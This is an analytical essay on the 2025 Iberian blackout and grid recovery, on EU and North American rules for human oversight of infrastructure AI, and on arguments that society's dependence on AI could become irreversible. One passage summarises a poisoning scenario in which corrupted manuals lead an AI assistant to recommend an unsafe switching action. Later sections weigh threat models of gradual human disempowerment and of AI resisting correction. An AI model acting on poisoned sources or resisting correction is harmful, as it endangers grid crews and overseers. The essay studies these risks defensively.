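ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of Europe's grid operators on its official investigation, adds that dispatchers had disconnected reactors when the voltage dipped during the surges. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff could not switch on the rest in time. Red Eléctrica had also asked another power station in the south to start, but it was not ready.

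Dispatchers were in charge of the grid throughout the morning, but they had less help controlling voltage than they had planned for. Eleven large stations required to control voltage were running, fewer than on any other day that year. The Spanish government found that several of them absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected, and that some were supplying it. At one station in the south, absorption seemed unrelated to the voltage. ENTSO-E notes that a station paid no penalty for falling short.

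### Twenty-seven seconds

The collapse left people almost no time to act. The times below come from ENTSO-E and the Spanish government, and the decimals are fractions of a second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
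| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19.6 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.6 to 12:33:22.0 | Frequency falls through all six levels at which relays cut off customers |
| 12:33:21.5 | The last alternating-current line to France opens |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses |

The first disconnection happened while the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. That was within the Spanish limit, but a transformer's protection was reacting to the voltage on its 220-kilovolt side. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines carrying less power. Both effects raised the voltage, which made the next plant disconnect.

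Nineteen seconds passed between the first event and the second. A dispatcher might have read the alarm in that time, but could hardly have found the cause and connected enough reactors. The grid collapsed within eight seconds of the second event.

Automatic relays acted fast enough, but they were the wrong remedy. As the frequency fell, they disconnected Spain's pumped-storage plants and then customers, in six steps that took less than a second and a half. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but here the main trouble was high voltage. Disconnecting them can raise the voltage more, because the lines then carry even less power and the grid loses equipment that absorbs reactive power. ENTSO-E says that the cause of the blackout made it impossible for the relays to stop it.

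The direct-current link also kept operating as set. Dispatchers had fixed its exports to France at about 1,000 megawatts, and it sent that amount until the voltage at the Spanish end collapsed 20 minutes later. In its usual mode it would have adjusted to the shortage, which the Spanish government estimates could have given Spain up to 3,000 megawatts more power. The government doubts that this would have prevented the blackout, since plants would still have disconnected because of the voltage.

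Even the official scale for grid incidents is set up for slower problems, since it counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a chapter of the investigators' report that a legal blog reprints under the title *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026).

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning machines to a change in frequency). ENTSO-E found no single cause. The blackout comes close to what Perrow calls a normal accident, in which a system fails even though everyone tries to run it safely, but many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

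### Disconnections that nobody can explain

ENTSO-E's 49-member team investigated for ten months but could not establish why some plants disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigators' explanation that the plants' owners had no recordings of the fault. The exact order of events is also uncertain, because not all the clocks agreed closely enough.

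Divided ownership made this harder. In Spain, dozens of wind and solar farms with different owners may share a private network that joins the main grid at a single point. One company may manage that network and hire another to run it, while each farm has its own control centre. The Spanish government struggled to find out who owned the information it needed, and sometimes had to wait for all the partners to agree to release it.

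An electricity system can become hard to understand even without AI, much as the water company's pumping station did. The investigators needed recorders at every plant, accurate clocks and a list of who was responsible for what.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need outside electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so a black start usually begins at a hydroelectric station, where a small generator or battery can power the water gates. The station then powers a line and a few customers, forming an *island*, a small grid that runs separately from the rest.

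Dispatchers have to enlarge the island in small steps. If it has 100 megawatts of generation running, connecting another 5 megawatts of demand slows the generators slightly, and they recover. Connecting 50 megawatts at once would probably stop them, and the crew would have to start over. AWS's engineers let work back into their overloaded system gradually for a similar reason.

When an island is steady, the dispatchers use it to start gas-fired stations, then join it to the next island. Before joining two islands, they must match their frequency, voltage and timing, because joining islands that are out of step can damage equipment or make both collapse.

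Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco. France energised a line into the Basque Country at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, ENTSO-E (2025) reported in its first account of the recovery. The first customers, in the border town of Irun, got power back at 13:07, and their demand was only 31 megawatts. Morocco energised its link to southern Spain at 13:04 and supplied 100 megawatts. France energised a line into Catalonia at 13:35.

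The main steps in restoring power needed different kinds of help. The official chronologies record the switching but not the conversations behind it, so the entries on people and communications describe how such steps normally work.

| Time | Step | People and communications | Outside supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:44 and 13:35 | France energises lines into Spain | Control rooms in both countries agree on the switching | France |
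| 13:04 | Morocco energises its link | Control rooms in both countries agree on the switching | Morocco |
| By about 13:30 | Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts | Trained station staff work with dispatchers | None |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese stations start | Trained station staff work with dispatchers | None |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Dispatchers join Spain's main islands | Dispatchers and stations match the islands before joining them | France and Morocco support several islands |
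| 18:36 | Spain energises a line into Portugal | The two operators stay in constant contact | Spain, with voltage that came from France |
| Into the next day | Distributors reconnect customers in blocks | The grid operator tells distributors how much they can add | Continued support from France |

Restoring power to nuclear stations was urgent because a reactor needs electricity for cooling after it shuts down. The stations have their own backup supplies, but these work only while the fuel and equipment last. By 14:46, a little over two hours after the collapse, all of Spain's nuclear stations had confirmed that they had outside power.

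The plan failed in several places. The link to Morocco dropped out at 14:34, and after an hour and a half of work the operators had to restart the southern island. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, mentions failed first attempts at black starts and lines that disconnected repeatedly, though by 15:30 Spain had eight islands running. At 21:39 a faulty breaker kept the operators from closing one of the lines to Portugal, and they took five hours to fix it. Another line was out for maintenance, which the operators had to end before they could use the line.

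Half of Spain's demand was back at 22:30 according to one passage of the Spanish government's report, and about an hour later according to another. The transmission grid was fully restored around 04:00, and by 07:00 customers had 99.95% of their supply.

### Portugal without a neighbour

Portugal's only land border is with Spain, which had no power to spare, so for the first six hours Portugal had no live grid to connect to.

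Portugal had two stations that could make a black start. SEP, the Polish electrical engineers' association, names them as the Castelo do Bode hydroelectric plant and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant. Both failed at first, but one succeeded at 16:11 and the other at 17:26. Portugal therefore waited 3 hours and 38 minutes for its first stable supply, compared with 11 minutes in Spain. The recovery sped up when the line from Spain became live at 18:36, and Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22.

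Portugal still finished before Spain, which had a much larger grid to rebuild. Help from a neighbour let recovery begin much sooner, but made less difference to how long it took altogether. In *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, a Reuters story published by The Sun, ENTSO-E board chair Damian Cortinas said that doubling the capacity of the links to other countries would not have made the recovery any faster. That is credible, because a first live line helps a dead grid far more than a second, but it does not mean Spain could have done without the first.

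Spain could probably have recovered without a live neighbouring grid, since several of its islands began with hydroelectric stations alone. It might have lost a few hours at the start, and the later stages would have been slower too, though it's hard to say by how much. The islands in Catalonia, the Basque Country and the south all had outside support, and a small island without it can reconnect only small blocks of customers at a time. Each failed start would also have caused a longer delay, because fewer other islands would have been growing in the meantime.

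### How often anyone practises

A recovery without trained people is harder to imagine. Red Eléctrica (2026) calls its teams key to the restoration. Companies usually praise their staff, but the chronology supports the claim. Someone had to work out why a generator would not start, rebuild the southern island and decide what to do about the faulty breaker. An AI model trained to plan black starts might have suggested the next step sooner, but people would still have had to repair the breaker. If the control room staff had known only how to supervise software, the first failed start could have delayed power to a whole region until an expert arrived.

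Most dispatchers never restart a national grid, so they rarely use these skills. ENTSO-E's recommendations for restoration cover black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. Digital Substation, a trade website, reports that the recommendations include mandatory black-start tests every three years, or sooner after significant changes to certain equipment.

Testing every three years can reveal a dead battery, but it is much less useful for training staff. A station on this schedule holds ten tests in 30 years, so if it has five shifts and one is on duty for each test, an operator takes part in about two over a 30-year career. Staff also need simulator practice, which should include generators failing to start, as happened at both of Portugal's stations.

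Communications need their own backup power because dispatchers cannot join two islands by guesswork, and ordinary telephone networks run on the electricity that the dispatchers are trying to restore. The attackers in Ukraine knew this and disabled backup power supplies and jammed a call centre. If a grid company trains its crews but lets the batteries in its telephone system run down, the crews may know what to do but be unable to coordinate when to do it.

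### Where people are too slow

In Spain, slow manual switching contributed to the blackout. Reactors with an automatic controller could have started absorbing reactive power without waiting for a dispatcher. These recoveries therefore don't show that grids should have less automation.

The Balearic Islands were importing 96.5 megawatts from the mainland when the mainland's grid collapsed. The frequency of the islands' grid fell to 49.009 hertz, but local generators automatically increased their output before a person could have acted, and nobody on the islands lost power.

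Relays on the French and Moroccan borders also worked as intended. They disconnected the peninsula within about two seconds of its falling out of step, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Eleven minutes later, France could supply power to the first line into Spain because automatic equipment had kept the French grid running. In this case, the outside help needed for the recovery depended on machines that had acted without human approval.

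ENTSO-E wants automatic defences that can handle fast changes in voltage, and says the technical solutions already exist. Red Eléctrica reports that Spain has started a new voltage control service. EPRI had expected the operator to start using the voltage control equipment on renewable plants in late 2025. With this kind of control, a solar farm absorbs more reactive power when the voltage rises, even if its output is falling.

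Automatic control will bring its own risks. Hundreds of wind and solar farms may use controllers from a few manufacturers, and one wrong setting could make many of them respond badly in the same second. Engineers can look for such errors by testing controllers before connecting them and recording what each one does afterwards. If the Spanish plants had kept such records in 2025, investigators would know more about why the plants disconnected.

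## Rules that require human oversight and a working fallback

A government can require that people be able to stop an AI system that runs infrastructure, that they be able to run the service without it, or that they practise doing so. These duties are separate, since a utility could have a working stop button but nobody who could restore power after pressing it. The European Union's AI Act clearly requires the ability to stop the system, but little more. Older rules for electricity grids come closer to the other two duties, although they don't mention AI.

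### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act reserves most of its duties for AI it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, that means AI intended as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the company using the AI must also be a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A critical entity is one its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same software in an undesignated company would fall outside this category.

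That condition does not account for shared dependencies. If a hundred small utilities with 20,000 customers each bought the same AI, one fault could affect two million people, yet each utility might be too small for its government to designate.

Read strictly, the AI Act's term "safety component" would exclude the AI that a service depends on most. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, but which the infrastructure can function without. Jama Software's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure* recounts that member states used a dam to explain the distinction during drafting. The mechanism that opens the dam is part of the management system, while the technology that monitors water pressure is a safety component.

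The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are less strict than that. They count AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. For electricity, they include AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but exclude demand forecasts and tools that warn a control room of a coming outage. The Commission excludes the warning tools because they are only one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without them. It adds, correctly, that a false warning does not cause an outage, but it ignores the harm that an alarm filter like the one in Shenzhen can do by hiding a real warning. It is unclear from the examples how the Act would class such a filter.

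Several exclusions also depend on there being a fallback. For instance, the Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems still work independently. But a company that came to trust the tool could later remove those systems, and the tool would then matter far more even though its software was the same.

### A test case: an AI that switches grid equipment

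Suppose a European utility, designated a critical entity by its government, buys an AI that restores power after faults by opening and closing breakers itself. None of the Commission's electricity examples describes such a system. The supplier could argue that the AI manages the network, like the mechanism that opens the dam, and that its purpose is to save time.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes that argument harder to win. It excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of purposes such as automation and efficiency, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A breaker that closes at the wrong moment can kill a repair crew, so the switching AI is probably high-risk. Having a dispatcher approve each move would not change that, since human involvement has no effect on classification under the draft guidelines, according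 to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The guidelines also treat linked AI systems as one, so the supplier could not avoid that classification by selling the planning and the switching separately. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

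If the switching AI is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias in themselves, and reject or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The stop button can work exactly as the law intends without restoring anyone's electricity. Suppose the AI makes 60 switching operations an hour on a stormy night. If someone stops it, three dispatchers take over, and each needs half an hour to write and check the order for one operation. Together they complete six an hour, so the backlog grows by 54 every hour.

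Article 15, on robustness, comes closest to requiring that the utility can run the network without the AI. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", but the article requires neither. A second copy of the AI on a spare server would probably count as redundancy. It would help if the first server broke, but it would repeat any mistake in the model.

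Article 26 requires the deployer, here the utility, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The utility must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) likewise lists competent oversight among a deployer's main duties. But the training is for overseeing the AI, so a utility could comply even if its dispatchers had never restored a district by hand. A provider could write regular manual drills into its instructions, which would oblige the utility to hold them, but few providers will want to advertise that their product needs them.

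Enforcement is also fairly light. Providers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. They must report serious incidents, but under the Act a disruption of critical infrastructure counts as one only if it is "serious and irreversible" or if the incident also seriously harms people, property or the environment. On a literal reading, a blackout that ended after 16 hours would not count unless it caused such harm.

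### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure AI, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The EU said it did this because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

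The date does not appear to have moved again. On 24 November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still gave 2 December 2027 as the start of another duty for the same list of high-risk uses. According to McCann FitzGerald's briefing, the obligations have not changed in substance either. The amendment did soften a more general duty to make staff literate in AI. Companies must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

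The exemption for systems already in use matters more than the delay. AI that a utility installs before 2 December 2027 stays outside these duties unless someone significantly changes its design, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility could install the switching AI in November 2027 and run it for twenty years without the Act requiring a stop button. Much will depend on whether retraining the model counts as a significant change.

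### What grid rules already require

North America's grid reliability standards were written for storms, equipment failures and attacks, and they set stricter requirements for staff. NERC, which sets the standards, requires transmission operators to staff control rooms with certified operators, who must pass an exam and keep up their training. Its restoration standard, EOP-005, requires a plan for restarting the grid, yearly restoration training for control-room staff, and a test of each black-start station at least once every three years. A companion standard requires regional reliability coordinators to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year.

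Another standard, EOP-008, covers the loss of a control centre. It requires the operator to have backup arrangements that can take over within two hours, and to test them every year by running on them for at least two hours. The main and backup systems must not depend on each other.

These rules require a fallback and practice in using it, which the AI Act does not. Two EU regulations from 2017 set comparable rules for transmission operators. But NERC's standards mostly cover the high-voltage grid, so they might not apply to an AI that controls switching on a city's distribution network, and the attacks in Ukraine hit distribution companies.

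The drills in the standards also prepare staff to work without the grid or the building, rather than without the software. A company could hold every drill with an AI planner suggesting the next step and never learn whether its dispatchers can manage alone. Two control centres that each run a copy of the same model might satisfy the rule on independence and still make the same mistake on the same day. NERC could fix much of this by requiring some drills with the AI off. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, the American law passed after the Ukrainian attack, only funded research into manual and analogue backups.

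The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive is broader, covering 11 sectors that include energy, transport, health and food. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies that count as critical entities. Each company must assess its risks within nine months of being notified and, within ten, take measures that let it resist an incident and recover from it. These include plans for business continuity and alternative supply chains, and the company must consider training and exercises for its staff.

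This directive is more useful than the AI Act on whether the utility can run without its switching AI. If the utility's own assessment identifies the AI's failure as a serious risk, the utility must prepare for it. But the directive requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures and sets no maximum recovery time or number of drills, so one utility may keep trained crews and hand-operated switches while another only writes a plan.

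### Two proposals for dividing authority

Researchers have tried to say more precisely which decisions people should keep. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that laws set only broad boundaries for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. They distinguish four forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | What people do | Where it suits |
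|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set limits in advance, then take no routine part | Stabilising a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and the point at which to escalate | Crises and disaster recovery |

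A single system can need several of these levels of human oversight at once. A utility might let software disconnect a faulty cable instantly but require a person to approve the plan for restarting a region. Under this scheme, work can be fully automated if its design keeps it safe. That makes sense for emergencies like the Iberian blackout, when the decisive events took less time than a dispatcher needs to understand an alarm.

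The framework's categories are still too coarse. It requires human approval for service restoration, but ordinary automatic systems on distribution networks already reconnect healthy sections of cable without it, and making customers wait for approval would usually gain nothing. The size of the possible error seems a better guide to when approval is needed than the type of task. Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulator training and operational testing, but their paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the framework.

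*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and infrastructure security, describes a scenario in which a transmission operator uses a supplier's AI assistant that looks up manuals and notes about the network. An attacker corrupts one of those sources. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks correct, and a tired operator with too many alarms accepts it. Other tools may reuse the false information, which slows the repair.

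They propose "bounded deployment", which means restricting what the AI can reach and change, requiring human approval at certain points, and keeping a way to undo its actions. They also want companies to measure how long it takes to contain a failure after detecting it. This is a better test than checking for a stop button, because it includes the time people need to realise they should press it. The scenario is invented, though, and the review organises other people's findings rather than testing bounded deployment in a control room. *Unified by Design*, an opinion piece in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that American utilities need unified oversight and security standards for AI agents, because one stolen credential could set off disruptions faster than people can respond.

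### An overseer who approves everything

The operator in that scenario had full authority to refuse and did not use it. Critics of human oversight can argue that most overseers will also fail to refuse, and the evidence on automation bias partly supports them. If the switching AI needs approval for 60 operations an hour, the dispatcher has one minute for each. Her approval also lets the company blame her, which may make this arrangement worse than having no overseer.

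Article 14 requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but this is a weak remedy because knowing about a bias does not remove it. It would be better to ask them for fewer approvals. If software handles the 57 routine operations within fixed limits and sends only three to the dispatcher, she has 20 minutes for each. An interlock that physically prevents a breaker from closing onto an earthed line needs no attention from anyone. The Act leaves room for such measures. Sharma and Pursiainen note that it can call for built-in constraints that the AI cannot override.

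Regulators could also make utilities report how many planted errors their dispatchers catch in a simulator. A low score would show that dispatchers' approvals can't be relied on to catch errors, although a high score in an exercise would prove little. The Act does not require such a test.

### Paying for equipment nobody uses

A fallback costs money every year and may never be used. A hypothetical utility with 500,000 customers and 50 substations might keep six extra people trained in manual switching, at €80,000 each per year, and maintain the hand controls at €10,000 per substation. The total would be €980,000 a year, or just under €2 per customer.

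Suppose a software failure would leave every customer without power for 24 hours, and manual switching would cut this to six. If an hour without power costs the average customer €10, the fallback saves an average of €180 per customer each time. It pays for itself if such failures happen more often than about once in 92 years, or about once in nine years if they affect only a tenth of customers.

So the objection is sometimes right. Manual controls everywhere could be a poor use of money, and Spain might have gained more in 2025 from automatic voltage control than from extra crews. Relays and other equipment that act too fast for a manual fallback need a second device of a different design. But a utility will tend to undervalue a fallback, because it pays the €980,000 while its customers bear most of the losses from a blackout. Competition makes this worse where a rival can cut its crews and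 charge less. A rule that applies to every company removes that advantage, which is a good argument for requiring fallbacks where a failure would be widespread.

### When the shared system is in another country

A utility can train its own crews but not the engineers of a foreign cloud company. If the switching AI runs in a data centre abroad, the utility may have to wait for those engineers during an outage, as AWS's customers did in 2025. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared dependencies like this can link organisations that otherwise seem independent.

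The EU's resilience directive requires critical entities to consider in their risk assessments, where relevant, their dependence on essential services in neighbouring countries and outside the EU, and then to take proportionate measures. But each company chooses its own backup, so twenty utilities may all choose the same second cloud provider, which might not be able to take them all at once.

None of the AI Act, the directive or NERC's restoration standards sets a minimum number of hours that a utility must be able to operate when cut off from its foreign computing suppliers. A utility could easily test its compliance with such a rule by disconnecting the link on a quiet night, with crews standing by, and measuring how long the service kept running.

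## The argument that dependence becomes irreversible, and its critics

A utility that can run for a night without its AI can still decide to stop using it. Several recent works argue that whole societies could lose that choice through many small decisions that each seem sensible at the time.

### How people could lose control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because institutions can't function without human work. Companies need staff and customers, and most customers earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

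If AI does most of the work, this protection weakens. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which gets its income from sources such as oil and can therefore ignore its people. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live comfortably but have little influence over what the economy produces, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to get necessities. This could happen because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the infrastructure they need to survive.

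Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one only moves the problem. For example, they say that if a government taxed the AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says more about infrastructure. Like the textbook chapter *Systemic Risks*, it argues that competition forces companies to adopt AI and that each step makes the next harder to avoid. Eventually, it argues, nobody can separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take back control. "The cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive," they write. The argument takes up four paragraphs and contains no measurements, so it describes a possible mechanism but doesn't show how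 far the process has gone.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the most careful version of the argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they examine each way that AI might cause a permanent catastrophe and ask what could stop it. They point out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, but be under strong pressure to keep it running because it has no workable alternative. Tested fallbacks and retained experts reduce that pressure. They also argue that dependence isn't necessarily permanent. Handing over decisions becomes permanent only if people lose every realistic way of taking them back, and a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

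### Which premises need AI to have aims of its own

Together these works supply most of the premises for the claim that dependence could become irreversible. Here, an AI has "aims of its own" if it pursues outcomes that nobody gave it, even if it is not conscious or hostile.

| Premise | Who argues for it | Does AI need aims of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes organisations to hand over decisions | Kulveit and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
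| Institutions stop serving people whose work they don't need | Kulveit and colleagues | No |
| People lose the skills to take over again | Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
| Switching off comes to cost more than carrying on | Hendrycks and colleagues; Sienicki and Sienicki, as a possibility | No |
| The same thing happens everywhere, so nobody can help | Kulveit and colleagues, who call the outcome "global and permanent" | No |
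| AI systems work against attempts to correct them | None of them needs it for this argument | Yes |

Kulveit and colleagues state that no AI has to seize power. People and institutions only have to follow their own incentives, so making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome. The argument therefore survives the objection that machines have no desires. But if no machine is resisting, people can change course once they notice the problem, unless doing so has become too difficult. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much harder it becomes to switch the systems off, and on who is left to help.

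### What it would cost to switch off

People have good reason to switch a system off when the expected harm of keeping it is greater than the cost of doing without it:

chance of disaster × harm done by the disaster > cost per day without the service × days without it

The number of days depends on how many people can do the repair:

days without the service = person-days of skilled work ÷ skilled people available

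The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI runs the electricity network of a region with a million people. Engineers discover a flaw that could cause a disaster within the next year, with harm worth €50 billion, counting deaths as well as damage. Replacing the AI with simpler controls takes 12,000 person-days of skilled work. The power stays off until the work is finished, at a cost of €200 million a day. The region has nine identical neighbours, and each can lend a third of its skilled people.

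| Situation | Skilled people in the region | Days without power | Cost of switching off | Switching off is worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region still has all its experts | 1,200 | 10 | €2 billion | 4% |
| It has lost three quarters of them, and neighbours that have lost as many send help | 300 + 900 | 10 | €2 billion | 4% |
| The same losses, but all ten regions switch off at once | 300 | 40 | €8 billion | 16% |
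| Each region has only 30 experts left, and neighbours send help | 30 + 90 | 100 | €20 billion | 40% |

If the chance of disaster is 10%, the expected harm of keeping the AI for the year is €5 billion. Switching off costs a region €2 billion if it does so alone, with outside help, so it is better off switching off. If all ten regions switch off together, it costs each of them €8 billion, so each is better off leaving the flawed system running. The flaw and the number of experts are the same in both cases, but regions that all switch off together have no outside help. Spain's grid operator had such help from France and Morocco in 2025.

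Help from neighbouring regions can also hide a loss of expertise. A region that has lost three quarters of its experts recovers as quickly as one that has lost none if it can call on its neighbours. Its managers may therefore see no reason to train anyone until the neighbours run short of experts too.

A long outage would probably cost more than the table shows, because food, fuel and medicine run out. If every day after the tenth cost €600 million, a 40-day outage would cost €20 billion instead of €8 billion. The higher running costs of the simpler controls would add to this.

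Even so, dependence in these examples makes people tolerate more danger, but they can still choose to turn the machines off. The outage would cost as much as the disaster only if it lasted 250 days, which would happen only if fewer than 50 skilled people were available. That is roughly the situation Kaczynski had in mind when he compared turning the machines off to suicide.

### Two cheaper ways out

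Crews could visit the ten regions in turn, so the regions wouldn't all have to switch off on the same day. Each region would be without power for ten days, and the whole job would take 100 days. The last region would wait 90 days with the flawed system. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over the year, waiting adds about €1.2 billion of expected harm to the €2 billion cost of the outage. The total of €3.2 billion is still well below €5 billion.

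Worldwide dependence therefore doesn't by itself make withdrawal too damaging to attempt. Withdrawal becomes difficult when every region has to stop using the AI at once, either because the danger is immediate or because nobody can disconnect one region without disconnecting the rest. Regions that share a model can withdraw one at a time if they control it locally, but may be unable to if control is central, unless the designers planned for it.

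The other way out of dependence is to train people while the system is still running. Training 900 more experts in a region at €50,000 each would cost €45 million and cut the cost of a simultaneous switch-off from €8 billion to €2 billion. The training pays for itself if the chance of ever having such a switch-off is above 0.75%.

Anyone who claims that dependence will become irreversible has to explain why people would fail to maintain the skills needed to run the infrastructure without AI. Utilities have weak incentives to pay for training, and the instructors eventually retire. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies may stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over the work, possibly years before it is able to.

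People may also never recognise the danger. The calculation assumes that someone has found a flaw and can estimate its risk. A slow loss of political influence gives no clear warning, and on any given day it will seem less urgent than keeping the power on, so there is never an obvious time to switch the systems off. *Gradual Disempowerment* is strongest on this kind of harm.

### Competition and the need for human work

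Competition pushes companies to automate, but they don't always give up their backups when they do. Delta's long disruption after CrowdStrike's faulty update gives any airline a commercial reason to prepare better, and some rules require preparation, such as those mandating restoration drills for North American grid operators. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can offset the pressure to take risks.

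A backup may still fail along with the main system, as Delta's did. Passengers can compare fares much more easily than recovery plans, so a company that saves money on its backup may lose no customers until something fails. The premise about competition is most convincing where failures are rare and customers can't see how well a company has prepared, which is true of much of the infrastructure people depend on.

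The claim that institutions will neglect people they don't need is harder to test. Oil-rich states give it some support, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions formed when a state needed its people can survive a large income from elsewhere. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need human work, so the claim is a reasonable worry that history can't confirm or refute.

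### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences says he thinks the gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition, and says the feedback in both only makes things worse.

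Jedlička expects people to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička also argues that beliefs about AI can have effects before the technology does, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank by making customers withdraw their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI.

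His complaint about feedback is overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do describe forces that hold institutions in check, including votes, strikes and the threat of revolt, and argue that AI weakens each of them. They also anticipate the objection that people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They still think people can intervene, and suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

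The underlying disagreement is about whether resistance grows faster than the means of resisting disappear, and neither side offers an estimate. Jedlička uses his historical cases only to suggest what might happen, and accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike is most powerful while the employer still needs the strikers. Dispatchers who walk out today can force a utility to negotiate, but they would have far less power if the utility had run its network without them for ten years. If this pattern holds, people will find it easiest to resist before they depend heavily on AI, when the reasons for resisting are least obvious.

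Jedlička's point about regional differences is more useful for infrastructure. The European Union regulates AI by law, the Chinese government controls it tightly, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds, and doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". In the switch-off calculation, a region that automated ten years later would still have experts to lend. But regions with different laws can still depend on the same software, as the CrowdStrike crash showed.

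Some of his other arguments make irreversibility more plausible. He describes *lock-in*, in which an early choice, such as the width of railway track, becomes hard to undo because so much else has been built around it. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people and companies whose income depends on AI and who would oppose any withdrawal. Lock-in isn't always permanent, however, since American railways eventually replaced more than 20 incompatible track widths with a single standard.

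### What AI adds to ordinary dependence

Hendrycks and colleagues compare future AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. The comparison only partly supports the argument that dependence becomes irreversible. Most people couldn't restart a power station, yet societies have depended on electricity for generations without losing control of it. Engineers constantly repair grids and replace them piece by piece while the rest keeps running. A society that can't do without a service can still change how that service works.

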